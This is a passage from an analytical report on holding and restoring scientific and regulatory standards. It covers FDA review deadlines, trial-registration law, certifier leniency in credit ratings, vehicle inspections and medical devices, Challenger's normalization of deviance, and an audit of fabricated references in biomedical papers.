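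Pivotal drug trials meet these conditions well. The United States accounts for close to half of the world's spending on medicines, and its patients can't switch to another regulator in large numbers. A company won't want to pay for one large trial for the FDA and another for everyone else. First trials in people don't meet the conditions, because companies can easily move those trials abroad.

In 2017 China joined the International Council for Harmonisation, in which drug regulators and industry agree on shared technical standards, and it began accepting foreign trial data when scientifically justified. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) reports that China approved 20 innovative drugs in 2019 and 66 in 2023. Chinese companies' share of the world's licensing deals with at least $50 million paid upfront rose from 5% in 2022 to 42% in the first quarter of 2025.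 A company that pays that much for a drug usually hopes to sell it in the United States or Europe, so it needs data that regulators there will accept.

Moving towards shared standards evidently didn't stop China's drug industry from growing faster. It may have helped, but China also shortened its reviews, put large sums of public money into biotechnology and let companies hire outside manufacturers. The figures can't show how much each of these changes contributed.

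A rejected application shows more directly how the FDA influences trials abroad. Eli Lilly and the Chinese company Innovent applied to sell the cancer drug sintilimab in the United States based on a trial run only in China. In February 2022 the FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 that the companies needed to run another trial whose results would apply to American patients, and the agency rejected the application the next month. Any Chinese company planning a trial could see from this what the FDA would want.

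A country has this influence only when there is a product it can keep out. It can't stop flawed proofs or exaggerated papers at the border, so strict rules for publishing would mostly restrict its own scientists.

### Review deadlines and drug safety

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees in return for faster decisions. The agency aimed to decide on 90% of applications within six months for priority drugs and 12 months for others. After 1997, the 12-month deadline fell to ten months. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. Missing the targets could cost the FDA tens of millions of dollars in fees.

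*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined how the deadlines affected approvals, using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. It estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug in each month of its review if it hadn't already done so. With the deadline in place, approval of a priority drug was eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth, and 12 times as likely as in the eighth. There was no such peak before 1992. For other drugs, the peak moved from the 12th month to the 10th when the deadline did, which is strong evidence that the deadline caused the peak.

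They then compared drugs the FDA had approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it had approved at other times, 337 in all. They controlled for the year, the disease, priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the disease and the company's experience. Drugs approved just before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of later receiving a "black box", the FDA's most serious warning, and 6.9 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that reviewers had too little time at the end to settle label wording and risk-management plans.

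The FDA had disputed an earlier version of this work in 2008. The agency couldn't reproduce the numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter admitted missing four or five warnings but said that the FDA's records also had errors. In the revised figures, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline later had a black-box warning or a safety withdrawal, compared with 5% of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Those percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying five of the 13 would lower the 15% to 9%. When Carpenter added approvals up to 2007, the figures rose to 20% and 9.7%, according to Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds*.

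The dispute remained unsettled after the 2012 study. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reanalysed the study with corrected data and more controls, and found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so both critics and defenders of the finding had a stake in it.

Reviewers might also finish simple cases early and use all the available time on difficult drugs, which would be more likely to cause safety problems later however careful the review. Results from Downing and colleagues (2017), reported in HealthDay's *Postmarket Safety Events for 32 Percent of Novel Therapeutics*, fit both explanations. Drugs approved near a deadline had safety problems at 1.9 times the rate of others, but drugs reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than the rest.

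*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) provides evidence that is harder to explain by some drugs being difficult to review. About 15% of US approvals came in December, roughly twice the average for other months, although no rule required this. Approvals also rose before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and before the Lunar New Year in Asia but not in America or Europe. Drugs approved in these busy periods later had more reported harms, and the December drugs were no more novel than others. Rushing therefore probably does some damage, but abolishing the legal deadline wouldn't end the rushing.

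The deadlines may still have been worthwhile. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster approvals saved at least 140,000 years of life and that the added safety problems took away at most 56,000 years. Cohen and colleagues also accept that rushed approvals could benefit patients if regulators are generally too cautious. A legislator who wants faster decisions could let reviewers extend a deadline once if they publish a reason, or require them to re-examine some drugs approved in a busy month, as Cohen and colleagues suggest.

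Making the FDA's income depend less on meeting the targets would also help. The agency learns within months that it has missed a deadline, but in the study by Downing and colleagues, the first safety problem appeared a median of 4.2 years after approval. In fiscal year 2025, fees supplied over 70% of the FDA's budget for human drugs. Every five years, the agency and the industry negotiate privately over how to use the money, while patient groups attend separate meetings, according to *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021*.

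### Turning trial registration into law

Congress also turned the medical journals' registration rule into law. The 1997 act that allowed approval on one trial had already ordered a public registry of trials for serious diseases, but many companies ignored it until journals threatened to reject their papers. In 2007 Congress required whoever runs a trial to register it, for most trials of drugs and devices after Phase 1, and to post the results in the registry, usually within a year of finishing. Journals could not have enforced the posting of results, because they see only the trials that researchers want to publish.

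In one respect, the law is weaker than the journals' rule, because it allows registration up to 21 days after the first patient joins.

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due under the law. About 41% had results posted on time, and 64%, or nearly 2,700 trials, had them posted at all. These results were public whether or not a journal published them. The law allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the FDA hadn't yet imposed any. Companies complied more often than universities.

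### How fast the law can change

Law has mixed results on the four tests used for agreements. It binds outsiders, and breaking it can have consequences far worse than embarrassment, but only if somebody enforces it.

| Law | Whom it binds | How fast people can set or revise it | What breaking it costs | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Substantial evidence" test | Anyone who wants to sell a new drug in the United States | Congress took 35 years to amend it; the FDA can reinterpret it within months | The right to sell the drug | The FDA accepts less evidence under the same words |
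| EU AI Act | Companies that sell or use AI in the EU, except for research-only systems | Three years to pass, eight months to postpone | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide sales for breaking most high-risk rules | Legislators postpone duties or narrow definitions |
| Gold Standard Science order | Federal agencies and, through grants, universities | One signature | An official correction or, for universities, possibly a grant | Officials apply it selectively |
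| Law on trial results | Whoever runs most trials after Phase 1 | Three years after the journals' announcement | Daily fines, on paper | Nobody collects the fines |
| Liability | Sellers of products that hurt identifiable people | Years, often case by case | Damages, up to what the seller owns | Victims can't prove the cause, or the seller can't pay |

Critics say statutory standards keep old checks in place after better ones appear. Until December 2022, for example, US drug law listed animal tests among the evidence required before a first human trial, although researchers had been developing alternatives for years. NSCEB argues in *The Future of Biotechnology Regulation* that rules built for small-molecule drugs don't suit cell and gene therapies, and that large randomized trials are impossible when only a handful of people have a disease. AI makes rules go out of date even faster. The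 European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models before they could pass it.

The objection applies mainly to laws that name a method. "Adequate and well-controlled" describes what a study must be like, and the FDA has applied the phrase to kinds of drugs that nobody had imagined in 1962. But the statute does require clinical investigations, which are studies in people. If AI simulations someday predicted trial results reliably, the FDA might accept one as confirmatory evidence, but it couldn't approve drugs on simulations alone unless Congress changed the law. That delay would be harmful if the simulations worked. Until someone has shown that they do, the requirement protects patients from companies that would save hundreds of millions of dollars by claiming they did.

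Legislators can allow better methods while keeping a minimum standard. NSCEB proposes a "regulatory sandbox", in which the FDA would try new review procedures for a limited time before adopting them widely. The amended AI Act lets the European Commission limit some requirements for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, where other EU law protects people at least as well.

A drug law could apply the same principle to evidence. It could let a new check replace an old one once the regulator had run both on the same applications and found that the new one caught at least as many errors. If the new check were a simulation, the applications would have to include many drugs that failed their trials, because one that always predicted success would be right about every drug that worked.

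## Holding a standard by independent certification

Drug laws can keep unproven medicines off the market, but few laws stop a company from announcing a proof or licensing a molecule that an AI system designed. Buyers can still refuse to pay full price for such findings until they have been examined by a certifier, an independent body that vouches for a finding or product, usually for a fee. If buyers insist on the certifier's approval, sellers have to submit their findings for examination.

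### How a market for certificates should work

Suppose half of the AI-designed molecules on offer work in the laboratory as their sellers claim. A sound molecule is worth $10 million to a drug company and a faulty one nothing. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most $5 million. Now suppose every seller applies to a strict certifier, which passes all the sound molecules and one in ten of the faulty ones. About 91% of the molecules it passes are sound, so a certified molecule is worth $9.1 million. A lenient certifier that passes half the faulty ones raises the value only to $6.7 million. Sellers with sound molecules therefore prefer the strict certifier, and buyers become suspicious of anyone who avoids it.

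Independent certification can hold a standard only if buyers lose something when a certificate is wrong and know which certifiers are strict. If buyers paid the same whoever issued the certificate, a seller with doubts about a molecule would choose the lenient certifier, and the strict one would lose business without earning anything for its care.

The seller usually chooses and pays the certifier, which gives the certifier a reason to be lenient. Having buyers pay would be safer, but they can often read a certificate without paying for it. Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to default, once charged investors. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) cites the observation that agencies began charging borrowers instead in the early 1970s, just as cheap photocopying spread. The same problem applies to scientific certificates,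 which are even easier to copy than ratings were then.

### Choosing between strict and lenient certifiers

Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, analyse how the owner of an idea chooses a certifier. A tougher one is less likely to approve the idea, but its approval persuades more people. In the basic model, a user who adopts the idea gets a benefit of

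*a* + *b* + *c*.

Here *a* is how attractive everyone already thinks the idea is, *b* is its hidden quality, and *c* is the value of any concession by the owner, such as a free licence. The owner picks a certifier, which learns *b* and approves the idea if

*a* + *b* + *c* + *απ* ≥ 0,

where *π* is the owner's profit if users adopt the idea and *α* is the weight the certifier gives to that profit. A certifier with an *α* of zero cares only about users. Users can't see *b*, but they know how lenient the certifier is, and they adopt an approved idea if its benefit is at least zero on average.

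The owner therefore looks for the most lenient certifier that users will still believe. In the table, *b* is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, the owner makes no concessions, and *π* is 1.

| Attractiveness (*a*) | Certifier's weight on profit (*α*) | Chance of approval | Chance with a certifier that cares only about users |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.7 | 0.3 | 30% | 15% |
| −0.4 | 0.6 | 60% | 30% |
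| −0.2 | 0.8 | 80% | 40% |

In every row, half of the ideas that the owner's chosen certifier approves would leave users worse off. Users accept this because the good half makes up for the bad. A concession can replace some strictness. If the owner in the second row gave users something worth 0.2, perhaps by releasing data and code, it could use a certifier that approves 80% of ideas instead of 60%.

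In this model, the best-regarded laboratories choose the most lenient certifiers. That is reasonable if reputation is a good guide to a laboratory's next result, but these laboratories' unusual mistakes then get the lightest check.

*The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2006) compared the model with the rules of nearly 60 bodies that endorse technical standards, mostly in computing and telecommunications. Bodies friendlier to technology owners demanded fewer concessions from them, such as free use of their patents. The pattern was stronger in fields with many rival bodies, where owners have more choice. The sample included only surviving bodies, so it can't show whether the strictest or most lenient ones had closed.

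An owner can also try several certifiers in turn. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole find conditions under which sellers first apply to a demanding certifier that keeps its rejections secret, then move to an easier one if it turns them down. They also consider certifiers that give quicker but less accurate answers. Researchers already submit papers to journals one after another, and a buyer who sees only the final certificate can't tell how many certifiers turned the owner down.

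Lerner and Tirole conclude that regulation can't improve on the owner's choice when an idea is mildly attractive, and that partial regulation does harm when the idea is more attractive. Anyone who wants to make strict certificates compulsory has to answer this argument. The best answer is that the people who adopt a finding often don't bear the harm of an error. For example, a driver whose car falsely passes an emissions test is happy with the result, but the exhaust harms the neighbours.

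### What competition did to credit ratings

For decades, Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the rating of US corporate bonds. Then a third agency, Fitch, increased its share of ratings in the median industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could use data from 1995 to 2006 to compare how the two older agencies behaved as competition increased.

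Their ratings rose where Fitch's share rose. A 14-percentage-point increase in that share was associated with a one-step upgrade for about one firm in five, or one in nine after controlling for each firm's finances. The ratings also became less informative. Firms with a "speculative" rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms with the safer "investment grade" rating where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

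Accounting figures predicted defaults just as well in the industries where Fitch expanded, which is evidence that Fitch had not just moved into industries where defaults were hard to predict. Such a move also wouldn't explain the higher ratings. Upgrades were more common among firms with more debt, which have the most to gain from a good rating. Borrowers could not have caused the change by avoiding the stricter agency, because Moody's and Standard & Poor's rated essentially every public corporate bond, whether or not the borrower paid. Becker and Milbourn think competition lowered the future profits an agency could expect from a good reputation, so agencies had less reason to protect their reputations.

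The study doesn't cover the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis, and it doesn't show that competition always harms certification. Becker and Milbourn mention a study of equity analysts in which competition had positive effects. Investors who use analysts' recommendations pay for them indirectly, and analysts make short-term predictions that soon prove right or wrong, whereas a bond's rating may take 10 or 20 years to prove wrong.

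### What competition did to vehicle inspections

Drivers in New York State choose which private garage tests their car's emissions, and the state sets the price. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by slightly less than 0.1 percentage points. Since 93% of cars passed overall, that increase amounts to passing about one in every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed.

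Several comparisons suggest that garages were competing by being lenient. Nearby rivals had no such effect on garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles. The effect appeared among cars from before 2001, whose test was easier to manipulate, and was close to zero among newer ones. New garages responded to nearby rivals about four times as strongly as established ones. Garages also lost business when they failed a car, because the car's owner was 11% less likely to return the next year, and repairs bring in far more money than tests.

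*Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) found a much larger effect in Chile. The government sets the number of vehicle inspection companies in each local market, and it raised that number in 13 markets between 2013 and 2024. Barahona and colleagues used more than 15 million inspections of older vehicles to compare pass rates at existing companies before and after a rival arrived. The chance of passing the whole inspection rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for the emissions test alone rose from 90% to about 95%, so companies rejected about half as many polluting cars. Measured air pollution increased by about 20%.

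The largest change came when a monopoly gained its first competitor. This probably explains the small effect in New York, where most garages already had rivals and many were already lenient. Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which has several companies, and also found almost no effect, although other evidence showed misconduct in Chile.

Both governments were already policing the inspectors. New York audited garages nearly 7,000 times in 2010 and revoked 66 licences, and Chile could take away a company's right to operate. Raising the standard doesn't solve the problem either. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately. An editor who demands stricter certificates from the same certifiers could get a similar result.

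### The Gujarat experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories must hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Their two-year experiment covered 473 factories, about half of which kept the usual system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

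Under the usual system, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. They reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. The reforms made auditors 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't. The factories then reduced their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, presumably because they expected the regulator to find out about violations.

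The experiment can't show how much random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements each contributed, because the same factories received all three together. Only the bonus for accuracy began later, and its effect is hard to isolate because auditors by then had a year's experience of the repeat measurements. But auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the reforms didn't succeed only by attracting more honest auditors.

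In the vehicle studies, New York and Chile both fixed the price of a test and audited the inspectors, yet inspectors became more lenient when drivers could go elsewhere. This suggests that letting customers choose their certifier causes much of the leniency, and that audits on the scale of New York's don't eliminate it.

### Badges for open data

Some journals certify papers by printing a badge on them. In April 2019, *Psychological Science* published its first issue in which every research article had an "open data" badge, meant to show that the authors had shared what readers needed to reproduce the results. For *What's in a Badge?* (Crüwell et al., 2023), at least three researchers tried to reproduce the results of each of the issue's 14 empirical articles. All 14 provided some data, but only six provided analysis code. The researchers reproduced one article's results exactly and three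 others' with minor deviations.

This was a single issue of one journal, and a result that nobody can reproduce from the shared files may still be correct. The badge failed because the journal awarded it for what authors disclosed, without running the analysis. Lovén cites the one-in-fourteen figure as evidence that certificates gradually stop reflecting real checks unless somebody audits the certifiers. A journal could now have software run the code before awarding a badge, which would confirm that the code produces the reported numbers but not that the finding is correct.

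### The PIP breast implants

In the European Union, private companies called notified bodies certify most medical devices that carry more than a low risk. National authorities license these companies, but manufacturers choose among them and pay their fees. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, hired the German company TÜV Rheinland to certify its breast implants. For years, PIP filled most of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. It knew when the inspectors were coming and hid the evidence. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, after several hundred thousand women around the world had received PIP implants. A French court sent the company's founder to prison.

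The certifier, TÜV Rheinland, had examined PIP's paperwork and quality procedures, and EU rules at the time didn't oblige it to do much more. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that a notified body, the EU's term for such a certifier, had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read a manufacturer's business records, but had to act if it had evidence that something might be wrong. By checking the purchase records, TÜV Rheinland might have discovered that PIP was buying far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold. In 2021, 11 years after the fraud came to light, a Paris appeals court held TÜV Rheinland liable for negligence. PIP had long been bankrupt by then.

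EU rules that took effect in 2021 require notified bodies to make a surprise visit to manufacturers at least once every five years. The rules also forbid a manufacturer to apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and require it to disclose earlier refusals. This makes it harder to shop for a lenient certifier. But the manufacturer still chooses and pays the notified body, so one known for making only the required surprise visits has an advantage over one that comes every year.

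### Qualified Research Institutions

TrialBlazer, the US plan to speed up early drug trials, gives outside organisations a role that resembles certification. These organisations, which HHS calls Qualified Research Institutions, include university hospitals, regulatory advisers and contract research organisations, which run studies for drug developers. They will work with companies to "develop and review" applications for first trials in people. They will assess the laboratory and animal data, the trial plan and the manufacturing, and send recommendations to the FDA, which makes the decision.

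An institution that has helped write an application is badly placed to judge it. It may overlook its own mistakes, and it has a reason not to tell a client that their joint work is poor. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen was in this position when it audited the energy company Enron. In 2000 it earned $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work for Enron, which collapsed the following year in an accounting scandal. Congress then barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

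The FDA's final decision is a safeguard, and a company with little experience may submit a much better application with expert help. The risk depends on how far busy reviewers rely on the recommendations. HHS wants the pilot to let them focus where attention is most needed, so they may look less closely at sections an institution has praised. The FDA could keep the benefit and avoid most of the conflict by having one institution help the company and choosing another to assess the result. It could also have its staff review a random sample of applications without seeing the recommendations, then compare the two sets of judgements.

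### Design rules for a certifier

These cases suggest a simple condition for an honest certificate. Let *G* be what a certifier gains by passing a faulty finding, mostly future business from a satisfied client. Let *q* be the share of certificates that somebody re-checks at random, *h* the chance that a re-check exposes the fault, and *L* what the certifier then loses. Leniency doesn't pay if

*qhL* > *G*.

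Suppose keeping a client is worth $100,000 and re-checks expose 90% of faults. An established certifier that would lose $2 million of business along with its licence stays honest if the authority re-checks about 6% of its certificates. For a new certifier with only $200,000 to lose, the authority would need to re-check about 56%. The new garages in New York, which became lenient fastest under competition, fit this pattern. An authority should therefore re-check newcomers much more often, or require them to deposit money that they would forfeit if they lost their licence.

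Somebody other than the seller should assign the certifier, because *G* falls close to zero when a client can't reward leniency with more business. A journal association or funder could assign certifiers at random from those with the right expertise. Barahona and colleagues prefer to give each local market to one company, chosen by competitive tender, so that companies compete for the market but not for individual customers. Their alternative is to assign each customer to a company and tax those who switch. In science, though, a single certifier's blind spots would affect everyone, and Lovén warns that a monopoly certifier profits by revealing as little as possible.

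The seller can pay for certification as long as it doesn't control who receives the money. A fixed levy on all sellers, paid into a common fund, would work much like the fund in Gujarat. Fixing the price is not enough, as experience in New York and Chile showed. The fee also has to cover the cost of a thorough examination, since a certifier that loses money on each one will stop doing them.

The formula gives a starting point for how often to re-check, but the re-checker has to choose the cases at random and arrive without warning. PIP passed its inspections because it could prepare for them. For AI-generated findings, re-checkers should also use different AI models from the certifier's, since similar models miss similar errors.

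A certifier should be liable when it was negligent, and should have to carry insurance so that victims can collect. It should not be liable for every error, because it would then refuse to certify anything unusual or charge so much that only large companies could afford certification. Certifiers should also publish refusals, so that a seller can't quietly try one certifier after another.

The most serious objection to these rules is that an assigned certifier has less reason to be quick. In Chile, inspection times fell by about 26%, or six and a half minutes, when a competitor arrived, though some of that may have come from skipping checks. A laboratory in a priority race could lose much more than a few minutes to a slow certifier. The body that assigns certifiers should therefore set a deadline and send the case to another certifier if the first one misses it.

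### Which buyers would pay for a strict certificate

Drug companies that license molecules from others are the most likely customers for independent certification. Suppose a company is about to pay $50 million for an AI-designed drug candidate, and there is a 20% chance the main laboratory result is wrong. A strict check that catches 80% of such errors saves the company $8 million on average, while a lenient one that catches 30% saves $3 million. The company should be willing to pay up to $5 million more for the strict check, and repeating a few laboratory experiments usually costs much less.

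Such companies already check findings, but mostly for themselves. Begley and Ellis (2012) reported that scientists at the drug company Amgen had tried to confirm 53 landmark cancer studies and succeeded with six. They didn't name the studies, partly because some of the original authors had asked for confidentiality agreements before helping. A private check protects the company that pays for it, but everyone else has to repeat the work. Several companies could share the cost of a certifier, but each would then reveal to its rivals which targets interest it.

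Insurers have paid for certification when they would otherwise pay for the damage. In 1894 fire insurers in Chicago began funding the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical equipment. An insurer that covers injuries in first human trials has a similar interest in whether an AI system chose a safe starting dose, and could charge less for a trial certified to a strict standard. Health insurers have a weaker incentive, at least where people often change insurer, because a competitor may be covering the patient by the time a harm appears ten years later.

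A fund deciding whether to invest in an AI drug company gains from a strict check of the company's results. Once it owns shares, the same fund may prefer a lenient certificate that raises the price the next investor pays. A strict certificate is therefore easiest to sell to someone who is about to make a large payment.

Nobody is about to make such a payment for most proofs or for the discovery of an enzyme with no known use. The laboratory might buy a certificate to protect its reputation, but it would then choose and pay its own certifier. A public funder or charity would have to pay to certify this kind of research.

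### Certification on the four tests

Certification can cover findings that the law doesn't, but only if the seller needs money or approval from someone who insists on it. The four tests used for agreements and laws give these results for certification.

| Certificate | Whom it binds | How fast people can set or revise it | What breaking it costs | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit rating | Borrowers whose investors or regulators rely on ratings | An agency can change its method within months | The agency's reputation, often years later | Agencies compete by giving higher ratings |
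| Open-data badge | Authors who want the badge | One editorial decision | Usually nothing | The journal accepts a disclosure without testing it |
| European device certificate | Manufacturers that sell most kinds of device in the EU | A certifier can tighten its practice quickly; EU rules take years | The certificate, the certifier's licence or damages | Manufacturers choose the certifier and prepare for its visits |
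| Review by a Qualified Research Institution | Companies that join the FDA's pilot | The FDA can change the pilot at any time | A poor recommendation, or a place in the network | An institution approves work it helped to prepare |

A legislator or funder can give a certificate more force by making it compulsory, but this may also make it less reliable. Lovén points out that financial rules required investors to use credit ratings, so agencies could sell even inaccurate ones. Scientific publishing doesn't yet have this problem, although some authors pay journals to publish their work much as borrowers pay agencies for ratings. Lovén proposes that funders require certificates only from bodies whose accuracy is regularly audited, and that authors disclose every certificate they sought. A funder could start by re-checking a random sample of the certified findings from its own grants and refusing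 certificates from any body whose findings repeatedly failed.

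## Detecting erosion and restoring a standard

The medical journals kept publishing trials that broke their registration rule, though they never repealed it. Standards usually slip this way, through exceptions that each look reasonable, so anyone who watches only for changes to the written rules will notice the slippage late.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through the joint. The designers had not expected hot gas to reach the O-rings. But the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident lists erosion, soot or signs of heat on booster O-rings after two of the eight flights from 1981 to 1983 whose boosters NASA recovered. The same was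 true of three of the five flights in 1984 and eight of the nine in 1985.

Engineers calculated that the gas could erode an O-ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that one with 0.095 inches missing would still seal. NASA therefore treated erosion as acceptable. On a flight in April 1985, one O-ring lost 0.171 inches and never sealed. The manager of the booster project imposed a "launch constraint", then waived it for every later flight, including *Challenger*'s. The senior managers who reviewed that launch didn't know the constraint existed. At launch, *Challenger*'s joint was at about 31°F, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight.

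The commission blamed managers who broke rules to keep to the schedule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan went through NASA's archives expecting to confirm this and concluded the opposite. Vaughan (2004) explains in *Theorizing disaster* that a waiver at NASA was a signed document that followed an extra review, so the managers who granted waivers were obeying the rules. The engineers who opposed the final launch had written the earlier assessments that called the damage acceptable. Each time they saw a new sign of damage, they analysed the damage and reclassified it as an acceptable risk, and a safe flight then turned that decision into a precedent. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance".

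The reviews before each launch didn't stop the erosion. Engineers at the lowest level argued all day over thick packs of charts, but by the top level the case for flying had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes, and the contradictory data had disappeared.

One disaster can't show how often accepted anomalies lead to disaster, because nobody investigates the ones that turn out to be harmless. But a search for rule-breakers at NASA would have missed the problem. NASA also set its limit on erosion after seeing the damage, which made it easy to choose a limit that the damage fell within. An editor or regulator can avoid this by writing down in advance the figures at which they will stop granting exceptions.

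### Five signs of erosion

| Sign | How to calculate it | Harmless explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| More cases under an exception | Decisions that used the exception, divided by all decisions | More cases are of the kind the exception was meant for |
| Decisions bunched before deadlines | Decisions just before a deadline, compared with the weeks on either side | Reviewers leave hard cases until last |
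| Movement between risk tiers | Cases moved to a lighter tier, compared with cases moved to a stricter one | New evidence justified the moves |
| Overdue follow-up studies | Late studies, divided by all studies due | Recruitment is slow, but the studies are progressing |
| Failures in random re-checks | Failed re-checks, divided by all re-checks | The people re-checking have become stricter |

Only random re-checks count errors directly. The other signs are easier to track because they come from records that most institutions already keep, but they show only where to look for errors. For example, drug approvals bunched before the FDA's review deadlines, but researchers still disagree about whether those drugs were less safe.

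A case can also change tiers without anyone reclassifying it. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a study of 385 US cancer drug approvals from 2006 to 2025 by Brian Shkabari and colleagues. They worried that the FDA was underusing accelerated approval, which requires a company to confirm a drug's benefit later. Meanwhile, more approvals relied on trials without a comparison group and on how often tumours shrank. A drug that gets regular approval on such evidence has in effect moved to a lighter tier, because its maker doesn't have to confirm the benefit afterwards.

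The trend in the share of required studies that are overdue matters more than the number overdue. *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reports that hundreds of studies that companies owed the agency after approval were behind schedule in September. That would be alarming if companies owed a thousand studies, but less so if they owed ten thousand.

### The growth of approvals based on one trial

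In 1997, Congress let the FDA approve a drug on one pivotal trial as an exception. From 2011 to early 2020, between 23% and 45% of each year's new drugs were approved this way, according to AgencyIQ's *In marked shift, the FDA is increasingly tolerant of single pivotal trials*. Since 2020, a majority have been every year. Conti (2025), in *The majority of novel drugs approved by FDA rely on evidence*, counts 35 of 55 new drugs approved on one trial in 2023 (64%) and 33 of 50 in 2024 (66%). The exception had therefore been normal practice for about five years when the FDA made one trial the default in February 2026.

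The exact share depends on what counts as a trial. AgencyIQ counts those listed on a drug's original label. Narayan, Irvin and colleagues (2026) instead catalogued 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved from 2016 to 2024. MacKenzie reports in *Many Drugs Approved by FDA Based on Results of a Single Study* that this put the 2024 share at 69.4%. The two counts differ much more on drugs with at least three trials, which made up 14% of 2024 approvals by AgencyIQ's count and 5.6% by Narayan and Irvin's. Anyone who switched sources partway through a series could mistake the change of definition for a change at the FDA.

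The increase has a partly harmless explanation. About 70% of the drugs approved on one trial in 2024 had a rare-disease designation, and a second trial may be impractical for such diseases. But the exception also spread beyond cancer drugs, which made up an average of 62% of single-trial approvals from 2011 to 2019 and only 43% from 2020 to 2023. AgencyIQ also found that the FDA generally didn't order more follow-up studies for drugs approved on one trial, which it might have done if it had been accepting less evidence before approval in exchange for more afterwards.

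The series shows that the FDA came to rely on fewer trials, but not that more of the approved drugs are ineffective. The chance that an approved drug is ineffective depends on how good each trial was and what other evidence supported it. Now that one trial is the default, the share of approvals based on one trial no longer measures exceptions. The share with one trial and weak confirmatory evidence would be more useful, but calculating it would require reading the FDA's reviews.

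### The audit of fabricated references

In May 2026 Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published a letter in *The Lancet* on how often biomedical papers cite works that don't exist. They audited 2,471,758 papers from January 2023 to February 18, 2026, all from a free public archive called PubMed Central. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method:

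1. Software took each reference that carried a PubMed identifier, a number that points to one paper, and looked up the paper.
2. It compared that paper's details with those in the reference.
3. If they didn't match, it applied filters to remove false alarms, such as abbreviated titles.
4. It searched four databases for the title.
5. If the title was in none of them, the team classed the reference as fabricated. If the title existed under another number, they classed it as an ordinary error.

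The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the part of 2026 that the audit covered. The system's precision was 91%, so about 360 of the 4,046 may be false alarms.

The true rate could still be higher. The audit skipped the 23% of references that had no PubMed identifier, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers*. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so many fabricated references may be among those the audit skipped.

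The increase doesn't show that reviewers became less careful. Few of them ever looked up references, and CIDRAP cites reviews that found errors in about a quarter of references in medical journals. Authors used to have little reason to invent a paper when they could easily cite a real one, but language models can now invent one without the author noticing. In the earlier formula, *w*, the share of submissions with this fault, rose sharply, while *m*, the share of faults that the check misses, was probably always high.

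The measure is still a useful warning, because checking that a reference exists takes less than a minute. If a fabricated one reaches print, the authors, editor and reviewers probably all failed to look it up, and they may have skipped harder checks too.

Fabricated references likely have causes besides AI writing tools. Most of the affected papers (2,564) had only one or two, which careless use of a chatbot might produce. But in one surgical journal, the same two authors were at the core of 11 papers that together contained 15 fabricated references. Topaz and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with a paper mill, a business that sells fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts. They add that changes in which journals the archive includes may also have contributed.

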